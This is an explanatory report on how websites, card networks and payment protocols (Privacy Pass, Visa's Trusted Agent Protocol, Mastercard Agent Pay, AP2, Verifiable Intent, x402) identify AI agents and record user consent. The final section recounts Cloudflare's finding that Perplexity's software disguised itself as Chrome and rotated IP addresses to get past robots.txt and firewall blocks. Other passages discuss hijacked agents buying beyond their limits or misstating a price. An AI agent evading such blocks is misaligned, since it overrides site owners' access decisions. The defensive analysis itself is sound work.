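| Decentralised and accountable | "Log in with" buttons | Visitors must register and reveal their activity to a third party |
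| Anonymous and accountable | No widely deployed system | Somebody has to make and enforce the rules |

Cloudflare is hopeful about *anonymous credentials*, which prove something about a visitor without showing who it is. It has supported one such system, Privacy Pass, since 2019. An attester checks the visitor, for example with a CAPTCHA. An issuer that trusts the attester then gives the visitor tokens, and the visitor can later present one to any website that trusts the issuer.

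If the issuer saw each token as it signed, it could recognise that token later and work out where the visitor had been. A *blind signature* prevents this. The small numbers from the earlier signature example are enough to show how. The issuer's public key is (33, 3), its secret number is 7, and the visitor wants a signature on the token 4. The visitor picks a random number, 8, raises it to the public power 3 and multiplies the token by the result:

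4 × 8³ = 2,048 = 62 × 33 + 2

It sends the remainder, 2, to the issuer, which signs it with the secret number:

2⁷ = 128 = 3 × 33 + 29

The issuer returns 29. To remove the disguise, the visitor finds the number that leaves a remainder of 29 when multiplied by 8 and divided by 33. It is 16, the signature on 4 in the earlier example. The issuer has seen neither 4 nor 16, and it can't work out the token from the 2, because a different token with a different random number could have given the same 2.

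Privacy Pass now handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mostly for privacy relay services. Cloudflare admits that if a visitor receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after using one, the issuer can't cancel the other 99. It also says websites have no way to report that an issuer's tokens are unreliable, so a new issuer can't easily build a good reputation.

Cloudflare is helping to develop Anonymous Credit Tokens, which would let a visitor prove a good history with a service without identifying itself. That would restore some accountability. A decentralised system would need many competing issuers, and Cloudflare says it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system. A website might still recognise visitors by their IP address, cookies or timing.

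In June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Websites with good evidence that a visitor is a person would issue tokens, which the visitor's browser could present to other websites. Search Engine Journal found no rollout date. A Register article reposted by SoylentNews warns that tokens could become another barrier, with visitors having to negotiate to be treated as welcome. Cloudflare raises a similar worry about anonymous credentials in general, which is that websites able to ask for one kind of proof can start asking for others, such as proof of an Apple or Google account.

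If most people's browsers carried tokens, a visitor with neither a token nor a signature would stand out more than an unsigned visitor does now. But approved bots could carry tokens too, and an undeclared agent running in someone's own browser might be able to use that person's tokens. A token would therefore suggest that a visitor is welcome without showing whether it is an agent.

### Cloudflare's plan for identifying users behind agents

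*Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, which Cloudflare's product director Bryan Becker published on 5 November 2026, describes a different gap, where a website recognises an agent but does not know whom it is working for.

Becker's example is Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords through Ezra can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, quotes the rule that Becker derives from such cases, the Intermediation Principle. Users and websites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent stands between them. Becker proposes four levels of user identity, and a website would ask for more as the risk increases:

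| Level | What the website receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Judge only the agent as a whole |
| Session | A link between requests from one running copy of the agent | Stop that session and leave other users alone |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Recognise the user on later visits |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that stays the same everywhere | Hold one person to account for high-risk actions |

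Websites could come to trust users with a good history and notice those who keep changing identity to avoid building a history. If a website reported an abusive user, the agent's operator would have to act, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Users lose more privacy with each level, and an identifier that stays the same everywhere would let websites compare their records on a person.

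Cloudflare already offers a narrower tool, the Hashed User ID. It turns an account's identifier into a fixed string of characters, so a firewall rule can single out the account without containing the customer's name. If ten customers reach a shop through the same agent and one places fraudulent orders, the shop can block that account and keep serving the other nine. According to Biometric Update, the feature is part of an early-access product that also flags logins and sign-ups by personal agents. The ID helps only when there is an account to act on, and the product can flag only the agents it recognises.

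Rijo notes that Becker treats agents on a user's own machine, such as OpenClaw, separately from this main argument, which concerns remote agents.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity launched the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to develop the rest, and the coalition intends to bring specific problems to the IETF. Tools for Humanity has a commercial interest in the outcome because it makes World ID, a proof that its holder is a unique human, which is one of the credentials that could serve for the highest level. Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed, and Biometric Update found no timetable.

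Cloudflare also plans to grant verified status only to operators that can show how they deal with abusive users. Becker worries that if websites shut out agents that follow the rules, people will use agents that don't. Stricter conditions for verified status carry some of the same risk, because small operators may find the evidence hard to produce.

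## Card networks: Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's agentic tokens

Visa and Mastercard keep their own lists of approved agents. Unlike Cloudflare, they can also mark the payment itself, so both the shop and the customer's bank may learn about the agent.

### How an online card payment works

An ordinary card purchase involves five parties. The *cardholder* buys something from the *merchant*, here a shop. The *issuer* is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the *acquirer* is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for the shop. The *network*, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the issuer and the acquirer.

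When the cardholder presses "pay", the shop sends the card number, expiry date, security code and amount to its acquirer. The acquirer passes them to the network, which passes them to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns by the same route within seconds. This exchange is called *authorisation*, and the money moves later.

A thief can use a stolen card number at many shops, so the networks also issue substitutes. In *tokenisation*, the network creates another number in the same format and records which card it stands for. The shop and the acquirer handle only this token, and the network exchanges it for the real number before the request reaches the issuer. The network can limit a token to one shop, one device or a short period, so it is much less useful to a thief. Visa bases its token service on the EMV technical framework, and phones use such tokens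 for contactless payments. Mastercard (2025) built its agentic tokens on the same technology.

### How Visa's protocol identifies an agent to a shop

Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. The protocol uses the same signature format as Web Bot Auth. Visa (2025) wanted to stop shops' bot filters from blocking agents acting for real customers, and to let shops see who those customers are.

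An operator first needs Visa's approval. It joins Visa Intelligent Commerce, the programme for agents that pay with Visa cards, and goes through three stages. The first two use only test data, and Visa must approve each move to the next stage. In October 2025, Visa's head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, told VentureBeat that approved agents meet Visa's standards for trust and reliability, but he gave no criteria and didn't say whether approval costs money. Visa also declined to say how long vetting takes.

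The operator registers its public key with Visa, which publishes the key in its own directory. Visa lists only the keys of operators it has approved, so a shop that trusts Visa's vetting can accept an agent it has never heard of.

The agent then signs its requests to the shop. In Lohe and Allen's example of how Cloudflare checks these requests, in *Securing agentic commerce*, the signature covers the website's name and the path of the page. A tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing (`agent-browser-auth`) or paying (`agent-payer-auth`). The agent must also include a nonce, which Web Bot Auth leaves optional. These additions would stop the replay in the earlier television example, because the order goes to a different page and needs the paying tag, and the shop would already have seen the nonce.

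If the customer consents, the agent can pass on details that help the shop recognise her. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) mentions email addresses, phone numbers, loyalty numbers and the Payment Account Reference, an identifier that stays the same for a card account even when tokens replace the card number. A shop can use this reference to find a returning customer's saved card, but nobody can pay with it. A person who browses without logging in gives the shop none of these details, so a declared agent may reveal more about its user than the user would alone.

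The agent sends these details in the query, the part of a web address after the question mark. The signature in Lohe and Allen's example doesn't cover the query, so it wouldn't protect the details. But Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions additional signatures for recognising the customer and for payment.

The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare, verifies the request with the key from Visa's directory. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops that covers both networks, advises them how to respond to each result:

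| What the shop finds | What the guide advises |
|---|---|
| No signature with a card network's tag | Apply the shop's policy for other bots |
| A missing field or a wrong date | Block the request |
| A signature valid for more than eight minutes | Block the request |
| A nonce that the shop has seen in the past eight minutes | Block the request as a replay |
| An unknown key or a signature that doesn't match | Block the request |
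| No errors | Record the nonce and trust the agent |

An agent with a faulty signature can therefore be treated worse than one with no signature. This could hurt honest operators, because the guide contradicts itself. Its sample request from a Mastercard agent has a signature valid for an hour, so a shop that followed the table would block it. The guide's sample code also accepts only Visa's two tags, although Mastercard's agents use a different one, `Agent-pay-auth`. A shop that copied the code unchanged would turn away every agent Mastercard has approved.

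Visa says that a shop can also verify that the agent has the customer's permission. But the agent signs with its operator's key, so the signature proves only what the agent claimed about that permission. The shop therefore depends on Visa to approve only agents that obtain permission properly.

### How an agentic token identifies an agent to the bank

Mastercard announced its system, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Operators must register their agents, which can then pay with *agentic tokens*. An agentic token is a substitute card number that Mastercard issues for use by one named agent.

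Suppose Nadia has a shopping agent and a Mastercard. She gives her card details once to the company that runs the agent, and Mastercard sends the company a token in return. When she agrees to a purchase, the agent asks Mastercard for a one-time security code. In Mastercard's sample request, the company supplies the amount, the currency, and the shop's name and web address. The agent then types the token into the card-number field on the shop's checkout page and the code into the security-code field. Mastercard tells agent operators to use this method for guest checkout wherever the shop has a simple web form.

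The token has the same format as a card number, so the shop doesn't need to change its checkout, and the payment form doesn't reveal that an agent is paying. Even a shop that knows the number is a token can't conclude that the buyer is an agent, because browsers and digital wallets use the same Mastercard service for people who do their own shopping. Mastercard can tell the difference because it knows which company requested the token.

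Visa also issues agent tokens, and its documentation describes in more detail how a token is linked to an agent and a user. The company that requests the token must register as the type `AI_AGENT`. The issuer can ask the customer to prove her identity, for example with a code sent by text message. She then sets up a *passkey*, a private key that stays on her device and is unlocked with, for example, a fingerprint or PIN. If this fails, the agent can't create a purchase instruction for her unless Visa has approved an exception.

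Some operators connect through an intermediary that holds one registration for many agents. Visa requires the intermediary to identify the particular operator in every call, which avoids the weakness of Browserbase's shared signature.

The same system enforces spending limits. Suppose Nadia uses her passkey to approve up to $120 for running shoes on a Visa card. Visa describes two comparisons:

1. When the agent asks for payment details for a particular shop and amount, Visa compares the request with Nadia's instruction. A request for $150 would exceed her limit.
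2. When the shop charges the card, Visa compares the charge with the agent's request. If the agent asked for $110 and the shop charged $150, the two wouldn't match.

The second comparison is hard because the agent might identify the shop by its website, while the acquirer uses a merchant number. Visa needs a way to work out that both refer to the same business.

Mastercard has similar controls. Its digital chief, Fourez (2025), writes in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that shops with closer links to an agent can also receive the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. The shop can keep this as evidence in case the customer disputes the payment.

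At authorisation, the network recognises the token and exchanges it for Nadia's card number. The issuer can also see that an agent made the purchase. *Mastercard x Checkout*, a post by the payment company Checkout.com, says the token makes the agent visible to all five parties. If so, a shop could find the agent in its payment records even if it never checks a web signature.

Mastercard's guide prohibits registered agents from using a card that the customer has saved with a shop, even if the agent has logged in to the customer's account. Without an agentic token, the issuer couldn't recognise the agent and the network couldn't apply the right risk controls. The rule doesn't apply to agents that have never registered.

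### Who learns about the agent

The signature identifies an agent to the shop's website, and the token identifies it to the network and the issuer. Visa and Mastercard each use both methods, but an agent may use only one.

For example, an agent could sign its web requests with its operator's own key and then type in an ordinary card number, so the shop would know about the agent but the issuer wouldn't. Or a registered agent could pay with a token at a shop that doesn't check signatures. The issuer would know about the agent, but the shop's website might treat it as a person or block it as a bot.

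This complicates the argument's second premise, that nearly all legitimate agents declare themselves. The share that do could be high in payments and low on the web, or the reverse, so someone looking for undeclared agents would need the figure for the setting they were searching.

### One purchase made twice

Suppose Nadia buys the same $110 running shoes twice. The first time, she uses a registered agent on a company's servers, and both the agent and the shop use everything described above. The second time, she uses an undeclared agent in her own browser, with her card number saved in its settings. The agent opens the same page, puts the shoes in the basket and types the number into the checkout form.

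| Party | Declared agent | Undeclared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Approves the purchase with a passkey | Gives the agent an instruction that the network never sees |
| Shop's website | Signed requests, tagged first for browsing and then for paying | Unsigned requests from Nadia's browser and home IP address |
| Shop's checkout | An agentic token and a one-time code | Nadia's card number and the code printed on her card |
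| Acquirer | The token, the amount and the shop | The card number, the amount and the shop |
| Network | A token issued to this agent, with an instruction to compare | A card number, with no agent or instruction |
| Issuer | Nadia's account and a sign that an agent paid | Nadia's account and an ordinary online purchase |

The shop can run its normal fraud checks on the second purchase, but none of them establishes who typed the card number. The security code suggests that the payer has seen the card. An address check compares the billing address with the issuer's records. With 3-D Secure, the issuer may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment, perhaps in its app. Nadia's agent has the right code and address, and if the issuer asks for confirmation, Nadia can give it herself because she wants the shoes.

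Visa's own analysis has the same limitation. According to VentureBeat, Visa examines more than 500 attributes of each transaction to estimate the risk of fraud. An agent that buys what its user asked for, with the user's card, isn't committing fraud, so a high risk score would be a false positive for fraud even though an undeclared agent made the purchase.

The agent might still behave differently from Nadia on the shop's pages, for example by filling in the form unusually fast. Visa complains that bot filters block legitimate agents, which suggests that some agents do look unusual to shops. But the issuer can't see most of what happens before the payment. 3-D Secure can send the issuer some browser details, but here the browser is Nadia's own.

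If the agent had logged in to Nadia's account and used her saved card, it would have been even harder to notice. It wouldn't have typed any card details, and the payment would have looked like her earlier orders from the shop. The shop might have stored the card as a token, but that token would belong to the shop rather than the agent.

Visa's network carries close to 300 billion transactions a year, according to VentureBeat, and presumably very few involve an agent. A payment without an agentic token is therefore almost always a person buying something, so the missing token can help identify an undeclared agent only if the network has other evidence of one.

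### Live use in 2025 and 2026

Both networks have moved beyond demonstrations, but most of their figures don't count payments. Fourez and Haymond (2025), in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, reported that Citi and US Bank customers could already use Agent Pay at the end of September 2025. They expected all American Mastercard holders to be able to use it by mid-November. Agent Pay could therefore be available on a very large number of cards even if agents never used most of them.

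Mastercard's guide also reports live purchases in Thailand, with Krungthai Card, and in Latin America, with Santander, but doesn't give their number. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce* (2025) describes Visa's first release, from September 2025, as a pilot. In April 2026, Visa launched another service, Intelligent Commerce Connect, as a pilot with partners including Amazon's cloud business. According to Mastercard's guide, Visa aimed to make it generally available in June.

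Other figures describe interest in shopping with AI. Visa's October 2025 announcement said that AI-driven traffic to American retail sites had grown by more than 4,700 percent in a year. VentureBeat points out that much of this was browsing and research, and the percentage doesn't show how small the traffic was at the start. Mastercard's guide cites a Visa finding from April 2026 that nearly 47 percent of American shoppers use AI agents for at least one shopping activity, which presumably includes people who only compare products.

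Visa has forecast millions of agent purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Three million would be about one in 100,000 of the transactions its network handles in a year. Merchants seem cautious. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Expands Agentic Suite to Help Merchants Scale AI Shopping*, 26 percent of merchants planned to invest within a year in letting AI complete a checkout, compared with 31 percent for product search and comparison. Nearly half put features such as autonomous checkout in the "later or never" category.

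None of these sources gives the share of agent payments that are declared. The networks could count the payments made with their agentic tokens, but like Cloudflare, they don't know the total number of agent payments, because their records don't distinguish undeclared ones, such as Nadia's second purchase, from payments by people.

### Whether agents have to enrol

An agent must register to get an agentic token, but not every agent that shops has to register. The networks offer advantages to those that do. Fourez says agentic tokens improve approval rates. American Express, which has its own programme, covers cardholders for losses caused by an agent's mistakes only if the agent is registered.

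Mastercard's guide tells shops to expect unregistered agents. It names OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent, open-source tools that people run for themselves. It says their traffic won't carry a card network's signature, but that this doesn't make it malicious and shops should not block such agents for this reason alone. Payments from these agents should get the same security checks as any other online purchase.

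This is quite different from Fourez's claim in October 2025 that signatures would let shops admit approved agents while blocking untrusted traffic. The guide isn't entirely consistent, because it also tells shops to apply their standard bot treatment to automation they don't recognise. Still, its advice on open-source agents goes directly against treating a missing registration as suspicious, and Mastercard wants these customers' payments whether or not their agents have enrolled.

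Some of these agents may soon be able to enrol. PYMNTS's *Lobster.cash Teams With Mastercard to Secure Agentic Card Transactions* reports that the payment service Lobster.cash will offer Agent Pay first on OpenClaw, which has more than a million agents. Because Mastercard creates the token on its own servers, an agent on someone's own machine might be able to declare a payment even if it has no safe place to keep a key for signing web requests. But users would have to choose the service, and those who don't could still give their agents an ordinary card number.

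## Agent payment protocols: signed consent and payments without a card

An agentic token shows the network and the issuer that an agent is paying, but it doesn't prove what the customer agreed to. Google and Mastercard have published formats for that proof. The customer signs a *mandate*, a record of what she has authorised the agent to buy, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against it. Two other designs, one from OpenAI and Stripe and one from Coinbase, let agents pay without a signed mandate.

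### How AP2's mandates work

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, and released version 0.2 the same day (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). FIDO's payments working group is now developing it. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

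AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* covers the goods, and the agent shows it to the shop. The *Payment Mandate* covers the money, and the agent shows it to the *credential provider*, the company (such as a digital wallet provider) that holds the customer's payment details. The card network and the shop's payment processor may check it too. Older descriptions of AP2 mention cart and intent mandates, which version 0.2 has replaced.

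Suppose Nadia is at her phone when her agent finds some shoes. The purchase then goes like this:

1. The shop writes out the order, with the items and the total, and signs it.
2. The agent fills in both mandates for this order.
3. Nadia reads them on a screen that no AI model controls, which AP2 calls a *trusted surface*. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
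4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the mandate with the order it signed and takes the payment.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the shop's signed order. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the hash. If someone altered the total after Nadia approved it, the hashes would no longer match. In a dispute, the hash also shows which Checkout Mandate belongs to which Payment Mandate.

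If Nadia wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs *open* mandates, which contain her limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its own private key and sends both kinds together. Anyone who checks them can trace the purchase to Nadia's signature, although she never saw the final order. A shop that can't tell whether the order fits her limits can ask for her direct approval.

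AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks a model, so it treats every AI model as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore can't contain a model, and ordinary code has to do all the checks.

### Whose signature it is

Either Nadia or the company that runs her agent can sign her mandates. To sign them herself, she needs a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, with a key that signs only after she approves. Alternatively, the company can show her the terms and sign with its own key. This is simpler to arrange, but, as in Visa's protocol, the company's signature proves only that the company claims to have her consent.

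This choice also affects what a shop learns about the agent's operator. If a company signs the mandate itself, the shop has to recognise and trust that company. If Nadia uses her own credential, she can give mandates to many agents, and the shop needs no relationship with the companies behind them. The mandate then proves her consent but may not name the operator.

AP2 leaves identifying agents to whichever shopping protocol it is used with. This makes sense for its purpose, because a spending limit works whether or not the shop trusts the agent. But someone looking for an unknown operator could find a valid mandate and still not know who ran the agent.

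### What the bank learns

Version 0.1 of AP2 required that the network and the issuer always receive two facts with a Payment Mandate: that an agent took part, and whether the user was present. Version 0.2 is weaker. It allows, but does not require, the shop or its payment company to add a signal about the agent to the message that goes to the issuer. The new Payment Mandate has fields for the payee, the amount and the payment method, among others, but no dedicated field for either fact.

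A company that checks the mandate can still tell from the signatures whether the user approved the exact purchase. She did if her signature is on the closed mandate. If her signature is on an open mandate and the agent's is on the closed one, the agent completed the purchase in her absence.

However, AP2 doesn't require the issuer, Nadia's bank, to check the mandate, so the bank may depend on the network to pass the information on. If the credential provider obtained an agentic token from the network, the bank would learn about the agent from the token, but wouldn't necessarily learn whether Nadia was present.

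### Verifiable Intent and the chain of keys

Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026, and has since contributed it to FIDO as well. It is compatible with AP2 and also uses mandates. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes three signed layers for a purchase in the user's absence:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
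|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The credential provider | Nadia's email address, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key | About a year |
| Instruction | Nadia's device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Action | The agent | The final order and the final payment | About five minutes |

Each layer contains the key needed to check the next one. A network that trusts the credential provider finds Nadia's key in the first layer and uses it to check her instruction. The instruction contains the agent's key, which the network uses to check the action. Another agent that copied Nadia's instruction couldn't use it, because that agent wouldn't have the private key that matches the one she approved.

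If Nadia is present, she signs the final order and payment herself. The agent only forwards them, so there is no third layer. Her approval lasts about 15 minutes.

The agent splits the last layer in two. The network receives the payment details and the shop receives the order, with a shared hash to connect them. The agent can also hide individual details within a layer, a technique called *selective disclosure*. Suppose Nadia allows purchases from two shops. For each shop, the software combines the name with a random value, called a *salt*, and hashes the result. The signed instruction contains only the two hashes. At the first shop, the agent reveals that shop's name and salt, and the shop recomputes the hash and finds it in the instruction. The shop can't identify the other name by hashing its competitors' names until one matches, because it doesn't have the other salt.

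AP2 hides details in the same way. The trusted surface can also add decoy hashes so that a shop can't count how many alternatives Nadia allowed.

Both systems enforce some instructions better than others. According to Mastercard, software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, but a product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. An order for the wrong size might therefore pass, unless the mandate specifies an exact product code. In AP2's sample mandate, the code for a pair of trainers includes the size.

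Verifiable Intent also can't detect whether circumstances have changed since the user signed. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the limits don't tie an agent's action to the state of the world when it acts. For example, Nadia might buy the shoes herself on the way home, and her instruction to the agent would still be valid.

### One pair of shoes, at $95 and at $120

Suppose Nadia wants one particular pair of running shoes for under $100 this week, and she won't be available to approve the final order. She signs two open mandates with AP2, shown here in simplified form:

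```
Checkout Mandate (open)
    item:       SHOE-39, quantity 1
    shop:       shoes.example
    agent key:  K

Payment Mandate (open)
    amount:     at most 9,999 cents
    date:       no later than Sunday
    payee:      shoes.example
    agent key:  K
```

The limit is 9,999 cents because AP2's range includes its maximum, and Nadia said "under" $100. AP2 defines the amount as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A verifier that treated that figure as cents would limit Nadia's agent to about a dollar.

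On Tuesday the agent finds the shoes for $95 and buys them. On Thursday, perhaps because a malicious web page has hijacked it, it tries to buy the same shoes again for $120. These are the main checks:

| Check | Who does it | Tuesday, $95 | Thursday, $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Nadia's signature on the open Payment Mandate valid? | Credential provider | Yes | Yes |
| Did the holder of key K sign the closed one? | Credential provider | Yes | Yes |
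| Is the payee allowed, and is it still this week? | Credential provider | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount at most 9,999 cents? | Credential provider | Yes, 9,500 | **No, 12,000** |
| Is this the right item, in the right quantity? | Shop | Yes | Not reached |
| Does the hash match the shop's order? | Shop | Yes | Not reached |

Every signature is valid on Thursday, but the purchase exceeds the amount limit, so the credential provider returns a signed receipt with an error instead of a payment token. Nadia's signature stops the agent from changing the limit. If the agent raised it to 12,500 cents, her signature would no longer match the mandate.

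The agent could instead leave the limit alone and lie about the price by signing a Payment Mandate for $95 that contains the hash of the $120 order. The credential provider might accept this, because it sees the order's hash but not the order. But the shop's payment processor must check that the token suits the order, and it would find a $120 charge with authorisation for only $95.

AP2 is much less strict about a second purchase at $95. The price is within the limit, the date is fine and all the signatures are valid. The agent isn't allowed to present an open mandate again unless the shop or payment company rejected the previous attempt, but AP2 imposes this rule only on the agent. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may refuse a repeat but don't have to, so a hijacked agent might be able to buy Nadia two pairs.

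Anyone can check the price from the documents, but someone has to remember Tuesday's purchase to notice that Thursday's is a repeat. As one remedy, AP2 suggests letting ordinary code hold the agent's key and check each mandate before signing. This protects Nadia from the model's mistakes, but not from a dishonest operator that also controls the code.

### A payment token limited to one shop

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to support purchases inside ChatGPT. The agent sends the order to an interface the shop has set up for agents, so it doesn't have to operate the shop's web pages. The shop replies with the total, including delivery. After the customer confirms, the payment company creates a token that only this shop can charge, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time.

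If Nadia approved $95 and the shop tried to charge $120, the payment would fail, as it would with AP2. But the original design doesn't include a mandate signed by Nadia. The token proves that the payment company set a limit of $95 at OpenAI's request. The shop has to trust OpenAI that Nadia approved that amount.

The shop knows who operates the agent because it has set up a connection with OpenAI and can authenticate OpenAI's requests. The protocol therefore identifies the operator better than AP2 does when Nadia signs with her own credential, but its record of her consent is weaker. Her bank may still see an ordinary card payment unless the payment company or the network marks it as involving an agent.

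### A wallet in place of a name

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. It is named after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's early designers reserved for future use but websites rarely adopted. The protocol suits small payments between programs, such as a cent for one article.

The agent requests the article as usual. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currency and the address to pay. The agent's wallet, a program that holds the private key to digital money, signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The server, or a company acting for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, a public record of transactions. The agent then receives the article. The payment is usually in a *stablecoin*, a digital token meant to keep a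 fixed value, such as one dollar.

The signature on an x402 payment proves that the payer controls the wallet, but the wallet's address doesn't name its owner, and anyone can create another wallet for free. The signature also doesn't show that an AI model is acting, since a person or a fixed script can pay in the same way. An agent that identifies itself only by an x402 payment is therefore still undeclared.

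Anyone can look up the wallet's other payments on the blockchain, and an exchange that sold the owner the stablecoins may have checked their identity. An investigator with legal powers could ask the exchange for the name, but the website that sold the article usually can't.

The designs can also work together. AP2's documentation includes a sample program that makes an x402 payment under a mandate while the user is away. The seller would then have evidence of the user's consent with the payment, but might still not know who operates the agent.

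| Design | What the seller learns about the operator |
|---|---|
| AP2 or Verifiable Intent, with the user's own key | At most the agent's public key, unless something else names the operator |
| AP2, with the agent company's key | Which company signed the mandate |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Which AI company sent the order |
| x402 | A wallet address |

### Adoption in 2026

Many companies support these protocols, but evidence that customers use them is hard to find. More than 60 firms backed AP2 at launch, including American Express, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But a company can back a protocol long before it processes a payment with it. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies, so developers can try them without moving any money.

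AP2's documentation says that the protocol will become critical when users delegate their purchases to agents "in the near future", but it also describes an existing Google feature that buys from a shop's own website at the user's direction. Google's main shopping protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, includes *AP2 Mandates* as an optional extension, which applies only if both the shop and the agent's platform announce support for it.

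Verifiable Intent was also at an early stage in the spring. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promised to build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months". On 20 April, Mastercard's specification was still a first draft, and its public GitHub repository had 47 stars, which work like bookmarks. Developers can use code without starring it, so the count is only weak evidence of low interest.

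The card industry as a whole hasn't settled on a method either. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported on 2 October that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do. This suggests that a card payment by an agent usually reaches the bank without a record of consent.

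PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for a winner. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that Ant International, a payment company based in Singapore, is working with Visa and Mastercard to make their protocols interoperable. Until such work succeeds, an agent without an AP2 mandate may be using a different protocol. Anyone measuring coverage would have to add up the declared payments from all the protocols, counting only once any payment that uses more than one.

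### Purchases that leave no mandate

Mandates record consent well. If Nadia complains about the $95 shoes, the shop can show her signed limits and the matching order. Thursday's failed attempt also leaves evidence, because the credential provider must return a signed error.

But that evidence exists only because the agent asked for payment through AP2. If it had typed Nadia's card number into the shop's ordinary checkout page, nobody would have requested a mandate or compared the price with her limit. The $120 payment could have gone through, with no failed check for the shop or the bank to investigate.

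Under AP2's rules, a shop that doesn't accept mandates can return the error `mandates_not_supported`, and the purchase may then continue through an ordinary checkout. An honest user's agent will therefore lack a mandate at a shop that hasn't adopted AP2, so a missing mandate, like a missing agentic token, isn't suspicious in itself.

Shops have a reason to ask for mandates, since the signed record could help them in disputes. If the networks made shops bear the cost of disputed agent purchases that lacked a mandate, many shops would probably start to require one. More honest agents would then use mandates, but the requirement would do less to expose covert agents because, as with web signatures, a shop can sensibly demand a mandate only from a visitor it already believes to be an agent.

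A valid mandate doesn't rule out a covert purpose either. An operator that pays with its own card can authorise its own agent, and the mandate will correctly show that the cardholder agreed to the purchase.

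## Perplexity's disputes with Cloudflare and Amazon over undeclared access

Some operators could declare their agents and choose not to. Cloudflare and Amazon have each accused Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a web browser called Comet, of disguising its software to enter websites that wanted to keep it out. Cloudflare made its accusation in August 2025, and Amazon sued three months later.

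### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Several Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked it. They had disallowed it in robots.txt and added firewall rules against both of its declared bots. PerplexityBot is a crawler, and Perplexity-User fetches pages to answer users' questions.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought several new domains that were not indexed by any search engine or publicly discoverable. On each one, it added a robots.txt file that disallowed automated access to the whole site and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, and Perplexity answered with details of their content.

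According to Corral and colleagues, when the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared agent, further requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked these requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific and drew on other websites, which suggests that the disguised requests had supplied the details.

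Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to fingerprint the undeclared traffic, and reported finding it across tens of thousands of domains. It put the volume at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity-User. If both ranges are right, between 11 and 23 percent of the combined traffic was undeclared.

ChatGPT behaved differently in the same test. It fetched robots.txt, which prohibited crawling, and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the prohibition and showed it a block page instead, ChatGPT stopped again. Cloudflare saw no disguised requests afterwards in either case.

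Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave all its customers, including those on free plans, a rule to block the undeclared traffic.

### Perplexity's reply and the limits of the test

Perplexity replied almost immediately. Its *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasts newer AI assistants with the bots of the early web, which indexed pages under rules set by website owners. According to Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot*, the company said it was fetching pages for its users in real time, not crawling the web. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) quotes the reply's argument that Cloudflare can't distinguish helpful assistants from threats.

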